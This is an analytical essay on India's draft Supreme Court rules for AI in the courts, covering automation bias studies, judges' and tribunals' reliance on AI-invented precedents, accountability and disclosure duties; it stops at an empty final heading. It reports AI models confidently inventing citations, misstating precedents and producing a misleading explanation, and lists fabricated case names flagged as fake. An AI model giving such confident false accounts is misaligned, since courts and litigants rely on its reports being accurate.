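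The premise about authority is the easiest to defend, but it establishes only who must sign a judgment, not who must do the thinking. A judgment signed after a glance would normally still bind the parties until a court set it aside. People can also agree to accept a decision from another source, though a criminal defendant has made no such agreement. The American Arbitration Association, for example, has developed an AI-driven platform for settling disputes privately, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*.

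Some evidence supports the concern about independence. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, researchers gave a ChatGPT model real police reports of common low-level offences and had it write more than 140,000 legal memos. The model systematically recommended prosecution, even when the evidence was minimal, there were clear constitutional violations, or it was told to take the defence's perspective. A judge who asked such a model for advice might not notice this tendency from a single memo.

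Language models may also be too open to persuasion. An Irish research team found that advocacy could sway an AI judge toward a particular verdict, sometimes to a remarkable extent, according to PILA's *Irish Study Finds AI Legal Decision-Makers Can Be “Talked Into” Verdicts* (2026). This appears to be the study published as *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which tested 20 models or model configurations as judges. A judge should be open to persuasion, but the outcome of a case should not depend mainly on which side has the better advocate.

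The main objection is that human judges are also subject to improper influences. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, cites evidence of anchoring (giving too much weight to the first figure mentioned), bias against members of other groups, and the effects of ideology. Asylum decisions have varied enormously between judges even when cases were assigned at random. Supporters of human primacy can reply that judges have different biases, so an appeal offers some protection. If every court used the same model, the appeal judges might receive the same biased advice as the trial judge.

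Direct comparisons with AI do not clearly favour human judges. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, to repeat an earlier experiment on 31 US federal judges. The experiment simulated an appeal in a war crimes case, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's rulings but sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Changing the model's instructions failed to make it behave more like the judges.

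In an April 2026 lecture, Eric Posner described a similar result for choice of law, which determines which jurisdiction's law applies to a dispute. The judges were inconsistent and occasionally made factual or legal errors, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. This is a strong argument for AI for litigants who want courts to apply rules equally. Posner was less sure that AI makes a good judge, since law students also apply the law rigidly and few people would want them as judges.

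Regulation 4 gives judges authority over "justice" as well as law and fact, which suggests that the drafters want judges to do more than apply rules mechanically. But sympathy does not always serve justice, and a defendant's likeable manner should not affect a ruling on whether a lower court followed precedent. These experiments show that models and judges decide differently, but not how much room judges should have to depart from a strict reading of the rules.

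The premise about reasons faces a similar objection. Posner argued that AI systems produce plausible legal arguments, but that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions". He also described a gap between how judges justify their decisions and how they make them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give an example from US trademark law, where courts claim to apply tests with up to thirteen factors but appear to use only two.

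Even insincere reasons have some use because an appeal court can check whether they support the result, and the same is true of AI-written reasons. But AI-written reasons may not reflect anyone's actual judgment of the case, and a judge who only glances at them before adopting them does not change that. This is a good reason to require judges to work through an AI draft, but a weaker argument against allowing AI drafts at all.

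Regulation 8 makes officers exclusively responsible for decisions they take with AI's help. They cannot use a hallucination or an opaque system as an excuse for a palpably wrong decision. According to LiveLaw, SCAORA objects that the draft does not explain how to enforce this when nobody can understand the AI's reasoning, a problem it calls the "black box paradox". This objection is strongest where the AI gives the judge only a conclusion. If the output cites particular pages of the file, a judge can check them without understanding how the model works, and can fairly be blamed for not doing so. But if the judge has too little time to read those pages, personal accountability mainly determines who takes the blame.

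Posner expects judges to rely increasingly on AI behind the scenes. But when a case could go either way, he wants "a human to flip the coin", so that people can argue about the result.

### Evidence on automation bias

All of this assumes that human review works, which SCAORA doubts because of automation bias. The association asked for "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop" safeguards for all AI outputs used in court. The second term usually means that a person monitors a system and can step in, but does not approve every output. SCAORA also cited the Supreme Court's July 2026 judgment in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu & Kashmir Bank Ltd.*, in which the Court insisted on human control.

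*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the kind of checking the draft requires. A court can give a default judgment when the defendant does not respond. The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review debt collection cases from Los Angeles with or without an AI tool. The tool recommended whether to find each legal requirement satisfied, and linked its reasons to quotations and tables in the case file.

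Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate per requirement than those without it, a relative gain of 6.0 per cent, and took 25.9 per cent less time. They caught most of the tool's mistakes, but on some points they followed a wrong recommendation where unassisted students had reached the right answer. The gains from good advice outweighed these losses. On six of the seven requirements, students with the tool were also more accurate than the tool alone, so they did more than copy its answers.

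These conditions were easier than those in a real court. The students had up to ten minutes per case, while the court's research attorneys have about four. The tasks were also relatively factual, such as checking the date of a last payment. If an AI misjudges which of two witnesses to believe, a quotation from the file may not reveal the error.

But judges also make mistakes without AI. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted default judgment and found that 4 per cent had major defects that should have prevented judgment entirely. Any assessment of automation bias should therefore compare AI-assisted judges with real, overworked judges rather than ideal ones.

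The form of the AI output also matters. Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. When AI highlighted passages in the original document, the students took 30 per cent less time with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. This is a small reason for caution when judges ask AI for summaries, which seem harmless but can draw the reader away from the original.

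Research on older tools gives less reason for concern. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed studies of software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending or missing a hearing, a use that the draft forbids. In the first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, judges who received the software's recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not receive them. Another study found that the recommendations' influence decreased over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi concluded that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance.

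That conclusion does not easily apply to AI-written judgments. A judge can override a risk score by making a different order, whereas rejecting a draft judgment may mean hours of new writing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Judges in a busy court would have a similar incentive to accept a finished answer, although the participants were not judging cases.

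The largest experiment with working judges was in Pakistan, whose trial courts share India's common-law background and heavy caseloads. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (*Courts of Tomorrow*, 2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, a chatbot that searches Pakistani laws and judgments, and training in how to use it. The second received the chatbot and general technology training, and the third received only the general training.

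District courts with more judges in the first group resolved more cases. At the median level of participation, each district resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3 per cent. Appeals per resolved case did not rise. This is encouraging, but appeals are an imperfect measure of quality because a litigant must notice a mistake and be able to afford a challenge. Reversals by higher courts may also take years to appear. The experiment could not measure how often judges would catch wrong advice, because it did not deliberately give them any.

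The chat records are more troubling for the principle of human primacy. In nearly 60 per cent of prompts, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, they asked the chatbot to carry out a task after they had apparently settled the legal conclusion. But in another fifth, they delegated substantive parts of judging, for example by asking which decision was right or requesting an order without giving substantial input. The records do not show how closely judges checked the answers.

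Training seems to help. Judges with specific training used the chatbot far more than those with only general training, but a larger share of their use was for summaries and improving text, and a smaller share was for open-ended legal questions, where answers are harder to check. Regulation 49 of the draft would require training for judges who work with AI, including on errors and hallucinations.

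SCAORA's warning is therefore plausible, especially for AI-written judgments in overloaded courts, but the evidence does not show that judges generally defer to AI. A blanket restriction could also deprive litigants of some of the gains in speed and accuracy found in Los Angeles. It might be better to require drafting tools to link every factual statement to the case file, and to have judges record a provisional conclusion before they see an AI draft. That record would also give an appeal court some evidence that the judge had evaluated the case independently, which the current draft rules do not provide.

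None of these experiments gave working judges flawed AI-written judgments to check under their normal caseload. Indian courts could run such a test before they adopt a drafting tool, by planting errors in AI-drafted judgments for old cases and counting how many the judges find. Regulation 36 allows trials of new systems away from real cases. Its list of things to evaluate includes the software's accuracy and reliability, but not how well users detect its mistakes.

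## Invented precedents and the duty to verify

AI tools sometimes invent court judgments, and Indian judges as well as lawyers have relied on these fake judgments. In July 2026 the Supreme Court held that a judgment that relies on an invented precedent cannot stand, even if the precedent did not affect the result. The draft rules are more lenient towards courts. They require reasonable care to verify AI outputs, but let the responsible officer skip the check by recording reasons.

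### Why language models invent citations

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next likely piece of text. Legal citations follow a regular pattern. "(2015) 6 SCC 223", for example, means page 223 of the sixth volume for 2015 of *Supreme Court Cases*, a series of law reports. A model trained on many such citations can therefore produce a new one with believable party names, year and page number, whether or not the judgment exists.

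Training can make this worse. Jhumkhawala writes in *Nothing about a fake citation looks fake* that developers' methods of training and evaluating AI tend to reward a confident guess over an admission of uncertainty. Guessing scores better because a guess is sometimes right, while "I don't know" never earns a mark.

Many legal research tools first search a database of real judgments, and an AI model then writes its answer from the results. This makes wholly invented cases less likely, but the model can still misquote a real judgment or cite it for something the court never decided.

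The Supreme Court of India's draft covers both invented precedents and misstatements of real ones. Regulation 3 defines hallucination as outputs that "appear plausible or coherent" but are factually incorrect, fabricated, misleading or unsupported by verifiable sources. The definition expressly includes misstating precedents, statutes and legal principles, so an AI summary that exaggerates what a real judgment decided is a hallucination under the draft.

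### How often it happens

Measured error rates depend heavily on the tool and on what researchers count as an error. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani, Dahl and colleagues, 2025) tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on about 200 questions about American law. The tools hallucinated in 17 to 33 per cent of their answers, compared with 43 per cent for GPT-4, a general model. These figures include answers that misstated the law or cited a real source that did not support the claim, so they do not measure invented cases alone.

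General models differ in how readily they guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI compared two of its models on short factual questions. One, o4-mini, almost always answered and was wrong 75 per cent of the time. The other, GPT-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer about half the questions and was wrong on 26 per cent. They gave nearly the same share of right answers, so the second model made fewer errors mainly because it declined to answer more often.

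Newer models have since overtaken all of these, and neither study tested Indian law or the Indian courts' own tools.

Even a low rate of false citations matters in a long filing. If 1 per cent of a tool's citations are false and the errors are independent, a filing with 30 of them has about a 26 per cent chance of containing at least one false citation (1 − 0.99³⁰). If the lawyer checked the citations and caught 95 of every 100 false ones, the chance that at least one remained would fall to about 1.5 per cent.

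False citations probably cluster in fewer documents than they would if each error were independent, because a person who copies one unchecked answer from a chatbot may copy several. In two cases that the Supreme Court considered in 2026, the original judges had relied on four authorities in one case and six in the other, and all ten were defective.

### Gummadi Usha Rani

This case began as a dispute over property in Andhra Pradesh. The plaintiffs sued for an injunction, and the trial court appointed an Advocate Commissioner, a lawyer who inspects a property and reports on its physical features. The defendants objected to the report. On 19 August 2025 the trial court dismissed their objections, citing four judgments:

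- *Subramani v. M. Natarajan* (2013) 14 SCC 95
- *Chidambaram Pillai v. SAL Ramasamy* (1071) 2 SCC 68
- *Lakshmi Devi v. K. Prabha* (2006) 5 SCC 551
- *Gajanan v. Ramdas* (2015) 6 SCC 223

None of the four exists. The year 1071 may be a copying error in one of the orders, but anyone who read the line carefully should have questioned it.

The defendants complained to the Andhra Pradesh High Court that the judgments were fake. The High Court recognised that AI had generated them and added a word of caution. It then decided the matter on its merits and upheld the trial court's order on 21 January 2026.

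The defendants went to the Supreme Court. Its order of 27 February, *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026), begins by expressing concern about how the courts decided the case, rather than about the decision on the merits. Justices P.S. Narasimha and Alok Aradhe said that basing a decision on fake judgments is misconduct, not "an error in the decision making", and that legal consequences would follow. They barred the trial court from proceeding on the commissioner's report for the time being. They also sought responses from the government's two most senior law officers and the Bar Council of India, the statutory body that regulates advocates, and appointed the senior lawyer Shyam Divan to assist the Court.

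This was an interim order that neither overturned the High Court's ruling nor settled where the fake judgments came from. Shrivastava (2026), in *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments*, reported that a litigant had cited them, but the order refers to the trial court itself "deploying" them. The difference matters for discipline because a judge who trusts a lawyer's citation is less to blame than a judge who copies one from a chatbot.

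The bench raised this problem at a hearing on 5 May, asking who is responsible when a judge's own research produces a non-existent judgment. Bar and Bench's *After trial judge cites AI-generated judgment, Supreme Court asks BCI* also reports that Divan recommended the white paper of November 2025 as a starting point. Earlier in the hearing, the bench said the AI committee was close to finalising its draft. Justice Narasimha chairs that committee, so he had both the white paper and a real example of the problem before him a month before the draft was published.

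The bench partly blamed hallucinations on the lack of "sovereign" Indian language models and on reliance on open-source algorithms. This is doubtful, because an Indian model that predicted text in the same way could also invent citations. The sovereign database that the bench also proposed would probably help more than an Indian model if it held every reported judgment, because software could then look up each citation.

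### Pooja Ramesh Singh

In the second case, Essel Infraprojects had guaranteed Jammu and Kashmir Bank's loans to Pan India Utilities Distribution Company. After the borrower defaulted, the bank applied to the National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai to start insolvency proceedings against Essel Infraprojects, and the tribunal admitted the application on 28 August 2024.

Pooja Ramesh Singh, a suspended director of Essel, appealed, arguing that a corporate restructuring had transferred Essel's liabilities to another company and that a renewed loan letter from 2017 did not mention the guarantee. The appellate tribunal dismissed her appeal on 11 September 2025. It relied on a clause under which the guarantee would survive a merger, and repeated six precedents from the first tribunal's order.

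Her counsel, Madhavi Divan, pointed out to the Supreme Court of India that the precedents were fake or misquoted. The judges checked all six themselves and set out the results in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), their judgment of 2 July.

| Precedent in the tribunal's order | What the Supreme Court found | Simplest check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| *State Bank of India v. Shree Ram Urban Infrastructure* | The citation belongs to a case with another name, and the quoted paragraph does not exist | Look up the citation |
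| *Everest Kento Cylinders v. Union of India* | Correct citation, invented paragraph | Read the quoted paragraph in the original |
| *ICICI Bank v. Urban Infrastructure Real Estate* | The citation does not exist | Look up the citation |
| *V.S. Dempo v. Reliance Communications* | The citation does not exist | Look up the citation |
| *Canara Bank v. N.G. Subbaraya Setty* | Correct citation, invented paragraph | Read the quoted paragraph in the original |
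| *Sarbjit Singh v. Union Bank of India* | The citation does not exist | Look up the citation |

The bank said in an affidavit that its lawyers had not cited these precedents and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The appellate tribunal then failed to notice them.

The bench was again Justices Narasimha and Aradhe. They declared "zero tolerance" for citing AI-generated precedents without verification, and made three main holdings:

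- An advocate who cites such a precedent without verifying it commits misconduct.
- A judge who relies on a fake precedent commits a "serious lapse".
- The resulting decision is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether the material affected it directly or indirectly. A higher court must set it aside even if only "an iota" of fake material entered the decision-making.

The Court set aside both tribunals' orders without expressing an opinion on the merits. It sent the bank's application back to the first tribunal, to be decided preferably within two weeks, and told the parties to maintain the status quo until then. It also said that the ruling does not affect the rightful use of AI.

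The holdings are harsher on lawyers than on judges. In February the bench used the word "misconduct" in a case about a trial judge's order, but in July it applied the word only to advocates. It also directed the Bar Council to prepare disciplinary rules for lawyers, but did not direct any body to do the same for judges.

### The Bar Council of India

At the May hearing, the Supreme Court first asked the Bar Council to set up a committee of experts, but said it was not passing an order. In early June the Council told Parliament, in reply to a question, that the existing law was enough. It said a lawyer who files a fake citation cannot blame the machine, because "the machine neither signs the pleading nor owes duties to the court". Choudhury writes in *Can lawyers face action for AI-generated fake citations?* that the Council considers that offenders can already face disciplinary proceedings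 under sections 35 and 36 of the Advocates Act.

In its July judgment, the Court turned the request into a formal direction. The Council must set up a committee, adopt a guiding principle to prevent fake citations and specify the disciplinary action for breaking it. The Court set no deadline, and as of early December 2026 the Council does not appear to have announced a committee or new norms.

The Council was probably right that it has enough power, but the existing law does not set a predictable penalty. Lawyers cannot tell whether a first unverified citation would lead to a reprimand or a suspension. The Council also cannot discipline people who represent themselves, and they may be more likely to trust a chatbot because they have no legal training.

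### Who is responsible under the draft

Regulation 8 of the Supreme Court of India's draft rules makes judges and other officers solely accountable for decisions they make with AI's help. They cannot avoid accountability for a "palpably incorrect, illegal, or harmful decision" by blaming a hallucination or the system's opacity.

The word "palpably" leaves some doubt about when an officer can use hallucination as an excuse. An officer who misses an obvious fake clearly cannot, but a subtle misquotation might not make a decision palpably wrong. In that case, the officer would still be accountable under the opening words of the regulation, but could perhaps plead the hallucination in mitigation.

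The same regulation then sets the standard for checking. Courts must treat every AI output as advisory and take "reasonable care" to verify its accuracy before using it. There are two exceptions:

- **Waiver:** the officer responsible for using the tool may dispense with verification "for reasons to be recorded in writing".
- **Certified tools:** outputs need no prior verification if the tool does only administrative work and the AI Secretariat has certified it as reliable.

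Regulation 43(6) places "full responsibility" on anyone who submits a document, pleading or piece of evidence that turns out to be fabricated, false, misleading or inaccurate because AI generated it. They cannot use the nature of AI output as a defence, and the court may make any order it considers fit.

Lawyers and litigants would face a stricter rule than courts. Regulation 43(6) does not mention reasonable care, so even a lawyer who checked every citation would be responsible for a mistake they missed. A judge would break regulation 8 only by checking carelessly or not at all, and could avoid the duty with a written waiver. Lawyers choose what to put before the court and sign it, which is a reason for some difference. But a judge's false citation does more damage, since it has the authority of the court and other judges may repeat it.

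The draft also does not specify whether the "person submitting" a document is the lawyer or the client. That question arose in *Deepak Raheja v. Omkara*, an appeal about insolvency proceedings against two hotel companies. Another bench of the Supreme Court decided the appeal on 15 October 2026. The other side complained that the appellants' compilation of judgments was full of AI-generated fakes. Thyagarajan reported in *Supreme Court laments lawyer blaming client for AI-generated fake judgments* that the appellants' Advocate-on-Record tried to place the whole responsibility on the clients. The appellants' senior counsel later accepted responsibility and asked for forgiveness.

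The bench criticised the Advocate-on-Record and considered ordering the appellants to pay exemplary costs, but dropped the idea after learning that the first appellant had died. It would have been odd to make the clients pay for a failure of legal research, because most clients cannot tell whether a citation is genuine. Regulation 43(6) should make the lawyer responsible for legal citations unless the client filed the document without a lawyer.

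### What reasonable care requires

The draft does not define reasonable care. For a precedent, it should involve at least three checks:

1. Look up the citation in a law report or an official database and compare the names of the parties.
2. Read any quoted passage in the original judgment.
3. Read enough of the judgment to confirm that it supports the point.

The first check would have exposed all four authorities in *Gummadi Usha Rani* and four of the six in *Pooja Ramesh Singh*. The other two had correct citations, so only the second check would have found their invented paragraphs. The third check is the slowest, but only it catches a real judgment cited for the wrong point, an error that research tools can make even with access to a legal database.

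A second AI tool can help with the first check if it searches a reliable database. Asking the chatbot that supplied a citation whether the citation is genuine does not verify it, because that answer may be fabricated too.

The exemption for certified tools also has a gap. Regulation 3 classes checking new filings for defects as administrative, so a court registry could get an AI citation checker certified and stop verifying its results. A judge might then assume that every citation in the file was genuine. Regulation 19 lists citation verification with legal research, which suggests that a tool whose results judges use would not qualify for the exemption, but the draft should say so expressly.

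It is harder to decide how much a judge must check in other people's work. The duty in regulation 8 applies wherever "any AI-generated output or information is used in any Court", which could include a lawyer's AI-assisted pleading if the judge relies on it. But judges usually trust the lawyers who appear before them, and the Supreme Court of India warned in July of the hardship if courts had to verify every judgment an advocate cites. At two minutes per check, a filing with 30 citations would take an hour, and most judges have many filings to read in a day.

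A sensible division would have lawyers verify everything they file and judges verify the authorities on which their decisions depend. That would leave judges far fewer authorities to check. Judges' checks should include precedents copied from the judgment under appeal, since the fakes in *Pooja Ramesh Singh* got past the appellate tribunal that way. Once a real judgment contains a false citation, later researchers may take the citation for genuine.

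More layers of review do not guarantee that fabrications will be caught. According to the July judgment, a junior lawyer at Pinsent Masons, a large British law firm, accepted a fabricated quotation from a statute, and the supervising partners missed it. When the court asked about it, the firm sent a misleading explanation, which its AI software had also produced.

Another approach is to limit what the software can do. In 2025, when the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales approved Garfield Law, an AI-driven firm, it noted that the firm's system could not propose case law. Indian courts could apply the same restriction to tools for litigants, who need help with forms and procedure more than they need precedents.

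### The waiver and zero tolerance

The waiver in regulation 8 is hard to reconcile with the July judgment. The draft does not restrict the reasons an officer may give, so "heavy workload" might be enough. It also contains no exception for precedents. On its wording, a judge could ask a chatbot for authorities, record that there was no time to check them, and cite them in a judgment. Under *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, a higher court would have to set that judgment aside if even one of the authorities was fake.

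The July judgment would almost certainly prevail. Under Article 141 of the Constitution, law declared by the Supreme Court binds every other court in India, and regulation 54 of the draft gives way to other law on the same subject. The waiver would therefore protect neither a judge's ruling nor the judge, who would still be solely accountable for it. It might also mislead a busy judge into thinking that a recorded reason was enough.

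The waiver could still be useful for other outputs. A judge deciding at night whether to halt a demolition might have a tenancy document in a language nobody present can read. Using an unverified AI translation for a few hours, and recording why, would be better than ignoring the document. A translator could read the document the next morning, and the judge could then correct any mistake.

The final rules could keep this use and remove the conflict by excluding precedents, statutes and quotations from the waiver. Justice Narasimha led both the committee that produced the draft and the bench that gave the July judgment. He and Justice Aradhe gave that judgment while the public consultation was still open. They mentioned that regulations were under deliberation but did not discuss the waiver. The conflict may be an oversight that the committee will correct.

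### Can a sound result survive a fake citation?

The Andhra Pradesh High Court upheld the trial court's order after deciding that it was right despite the fake judgments. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, by contrast, the Supreme Court refused to consider whether the result was right.

The High Court's approach is closer to how appeals normally work. Under section 99 of the Code of Civil Procedure, an appeal court does not reverse a decree for an error that does not affect the merits or the court's jurisdiction. This also protects the winning party, who may have done nothing wrong. According to its affidavit, Jammu and Kashmir Bank did not supply the false precedents. It still lost an order it had obtained 22 months earlier, although the appellate tribunal had recorded that nobody denied the debt or default. If the first tribunal reaches the same result again, the main effect of losing the order will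 have been delay.

There are also good arguments for the stricter rule. Litigants are entitled to a decision by a judge who has considered the law, and an appeal court cannot know what the judge would have decided without the invented precedents. A rule that excused harmless fakes would also give judges less reason to check, because they would face no consequence unless someone noticed the fake and proved that it changed the result.

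But "an iota" is too strict if courts apply it literally. A 200-page judgment might cite 50 genuine authorities and one fake in a passing remark. Setting the judgment aside would mean a new hearing for everyone, including witnesses in some cases. The effect would be more serious in a criminal trial, because if a court acquitted a man after carefully reviewing the evidence but cited one invented precedent on a minor point, the July ruling would seem to require setting the acquittal aside. The Supreme Court did not discuss such cases.

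The draft's broad definition of hallucination could make the rule even stricter. The July judgment condemns relying on "fake or hallucinated" material as precedent. If "hallucinated" had the meaning given in regulation 3, relying on an AI summary that slightly misstated a real judgment would be enough to void a decision. A judge who misreads a precedent without AI's help makes an ordinary legal error, and an appeal court considers whether the error mattered. The Supreme Court probably did not intend to treat the two mistakes so differently, since all six precedents before it contained invented citations or text.

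*Deepak Raheja* shows one limit to the rule. The respondents argued that the Court should not hear the appellants on the merits because of their conduct. The bench heard the appeals anyway and dismissed them, without deciding whether particular judgments in the compilation were fake. This is consistent with the July ruling if the bench did not rely on the disputed material. A false citation in a party's filing should lead to a penalty for the person responsible, but it need not affect a judgment that does not rely on it.

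When the judgment itself contains false citations, the appeal court would often do better to decide the disputed point afresh, using genuine authorities. The parties would get a properly reasoned decision without starting again, and the judge could face a separate inquiry. If the appeal court cannot do this, for example because the case depends on witnesses it has not heard, it should send the case back.

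The draft has no specific rule on what happens to a judgment that relies on invented precedents. Regulation 20 forbids findings based only on AI-generated information, so regulation 52, which provides a remedy for prohibited uses of AI, would apply if a finding of law rested solely on invented precedents. If the judge also relied on a genuine authority or the words of a contract, a party challenging the judgment would probably have to appeal in the ordinary way.

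### False citations after the July ruling

Several High Courts have also acted against false citations. The High Court of Jammu & Kashmir and Ladakh ruled in June 2026 that the judge who writes an order is solely responsible for its accuracy, according to *HC cautions Judicial Officers against blind reliance on AI, unverified citations* (Verma, 2026). This is close to the draft's rule on accountability. *AI-Generated Fake Judgments Under Fire* (Tijoriwala) reports that the Bombay High Court has ordered costs over such citations and told advocates to check the output of AI tools.

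These warnings have not stopped the practice, even among government lawyers. In November 2026 the Madhya Pradesh High Court decided *Piyush Mani Tiwari v. State of Madhya Pradesh*, a challenge by a police officer whom the State dismissed in 2024 after a cleaner's accusation. The State argued that the High Court could not reassess the evidence and cited a Supreme Court judgment called *State of Andhra Pradesh v. S.S. Mohammad Nisar*, (2008) 5 SCC 230.

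No such judgment exists. The citation belongs to Manu Sharma, a case about the suspension of a criminal sentence. Bar and Bench's *Madhya Pradesh High Court slams State for citing fictitious case law* reports that Justice Vivek Kumar Singh found it apparent that the State had "blindly resorted" to AI to draft its reply. The State's lawyers could have found a genuine authority, since Indian courts have long accepted limits on reassessing evidence in disciplinary cases.

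The State lost on other grounds. The New Indian Express' *MP HC slams State for citing 'fictitious' SC ruling, blames AI* (2026) reports that the High Court quashed the dismissal. The State had relied on Article 311(2)(b) of the Constitution, which allows dismissal without an inquiry when holding one is not reasonably practicable. Hindustan Times' *MP High Court pulls up state government for using AI* (2026) reports that the court held the State could not skip the inquiry in this case, but allowed it to hold a fresh inquiry.

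Justice Singh cautioned the State against "reckless practices" and sent the judgment to its Law Secretary and its Advocate General, the State's chief lawyer. He expects the Advocate General's office to ensure that the lawyers who draft pleadings verify every citation before anyone swears to the pleadings on affidavit. This may do more good than a fine, because the office handles many cases and can require this check in all of them.

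Less than two weeks later, an order on the same High Court's website indicated that a judge had used AI to draft it, according to Pahwa (2026) in *MP High Court Order Indicates Use Of AI Prompt*. The order concerned the valuation of a lawsuit and the court fees. A judge who drafts with AI has to check the citations as carefully as the State's lawyers should have, since one invented precedent would be enough to undo the order under the July ruling.

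## Telling the court and the parties that AI was used

The draft would require courts to inform the parties when AI materially assists with their case. Lawyers and litigants would have to declare any AI tool they used to prepare a filing, even one that only corrected the grammar. Lawyers and accountants object that a certificate attached to almost every filing would be useless. New York's courts have decided against such a duty, and an official review in England and Wales has rejected it for lawyers' written arguments.

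### The duties in regulation 43

Regulation 43 of the Supreme Court of India's draft contains five rules on disclosure:

- **Notice to the parties:** A court must inform the parties when an AI tool "materially assists" in case management, document analysis or judicial administration in a way that may affect their proceedings. The notice must be timely and accessible.
- **Certificate from lawyers and parties:** Anyone who uses an AI tool to prepare or submit a document, pleading or piece of evidence must disclose this to the court when filing it.
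- **Declaration by courts:** Courts must declare "any Court-initiated AI use in any Court process" on a form of their own.
- **Further questions:** A court may ask which AI system a filer used, how much it helped and what the filer did to check its output.
- **Synthetic data:** Anyone who uses synthetic data or information in a judicial proceeding must disclose this to the court, in a form that the Appropriate Authority may prescribe.

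Only the notice to the parties depends on whether AI made a material difference. Lawyers must certify every use, however minor. Courts must also declare every use, but the regulation does not specify who receives the declaration or when. If staff had to complete a form each time software prepared a cause list, they would lose some of the time the software saved.

It is also unclear how much the parties would learn about the judge's own use of AI. Regulation 43(2) extends the duty of notice to all the permitted uses in regulation 19, which include legal research but not writing judgments. A party might learn that AI found the precedents but not that it drafted the judgment, unless the court put its own declaration in the case file. A sentence in the judgment itself disclosing the use of AI would be simpler, and an appeal court would then know to check the citations.

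The draft does not define "timely". If software transcribes a witness's evidence, the parties need to know while people still remember what the witness said. Notice given with the judgment would come too late for them to correct the transcript. Regulation 43 also gives the parties no right to object to a tool, or to ask the court the questions that the court may ask them.

### The missing forms

The published draft omits Annexure I, the certificate for lawyers and parties, and Annexure II, the declaration for courts. The Chartered Accountants Association, Surat (2026), whose members represent taxpayers before tax tribunals, complained to the Court on 11 June that people were commenting on the disclosure requirements without having seen the forms. The Court's notice of 16 June, which extended the deadline for comments, did not mention the forms.

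The forms would largely determine how burdensome the duty is. Ticking a box takes seconds, but listing every tool, prompt and affected paragraph could take longer than writing the document. The regulation requires a "duly executed" declaration or certificate, which leaves open whether a signature is enough or the filer must swear it before an official. The association wants short check-box forms and another comment period on them. A short form should be enough, because the court can ask for details when it has reason to.

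### Everyday software

The draft's exclusion for general-purpose software without built-in AI covers fewer programs every year, because developers keep adding AI to word processors, search engines and email. As the Surat accountants put it, "there is hardly a pen left without a chip in it". An advisory committee noted in the New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) that people can use AI without knowing it. Lawyers who don't know whether they used AI cannot reliably certify that they did or didn't.

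The accountants propose requiring a certificate from a filer only if AI generated the substantive content of the filing. They would exempt AI help with grammar, formatting, search, transcription or translation if the filer had verified the result.

| Use of AI | Certificate under the draft? | Certificate under the accountants' threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| A grammar checker with built-in AI corrects a petition | Yes | No |
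| A search engine summarises a statute, and the lawyer then reads the statute | Probably | No |
| Software translates a client's papers | Yes | No, if the filer has verified the translation |
| A chatbot writes the first draft of a petition | Yes | Yes |
| A lawyer uses a chatbot to draft a habeas corpus petition within hours | Yes, with no exception for urgency | Yes |

A spelling checker that only compares words with a list is not AI under the draft, but a tool that rewrites sentences with a language model is. Telling the judge that a filer used such a tool would usually serve no purpose. But the tool can change the meaning, for example by shortening "the tenant may have paid" to "the tenant paid", so it makes sense to exempt text from disclosure only if the filer has checked it.

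It is harder to say whether a lawyer must disclose having read a search engine's AI summary while preparing a petition. The lawyer has used an AI tool, but regulation 43 requires disclosure of the "AI-assisted character" of the material filed, and a petition that contains nothing from the summary arguably has no such character. This argument would not help a lawyer who copied the summary into the petition.

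Translation is the everyday use of AI that a judge has most reason to know about. If a lawyer files a machine translation of a Gujarati lease, a judge who does not read Gujarati cannot tell from the fluent English that a clause is wrong. The accountants' exemption is therefore too wide here, even though it requires verification. Labelling the translation as machine-produced and naming the person who checked it would be more useful than a general certificate. The draft already requires human verification when courts translate documents with AI.

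A pleading first drafted by a chatbot clearly needs a certificate, even if the lawyer rewrites most of it. It may also need verification through "a designated centralised mechanism", because the draft rules' definition of generative AI bars anyone from filing AI-generated content without such verification. If this applied to every pleading that a chatbot helped to write, one mechanism would have to process a large share of a court's filings. The definition expressly includes text, though the drafters may have been thinking of synthetic evidence.

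Supreme Court Observer warns that the declaration could give the registry another ground for objecting to urgent filings. The Supreme Court's two-day period for listing habeas corpus petitions begins only after the lawyers have corrected any defects, so a missing form could keep someone in custody for longer. Central verification could cause a much longer delay.

Regulation 56 would let a chief justice relax regulation 43 for a particular "set of circumstances" by recording reasons. A chief justice could probably use this power to let lawyers file an urgent petition first and the certificate later. Putting the exception in regulation 43 itself would be safer, because a lawyer trying to get someone released at night should not have to check whether the local High Court has made one.

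Oddly, the lack of a threshold also means that a lawyer who checked a petition with the Supreme Court registry's own defect-finding prototype would apparently have to certify that use to the Court, because the lawyer would be using an AI tool to prepare a filing.

### The case for disclosure

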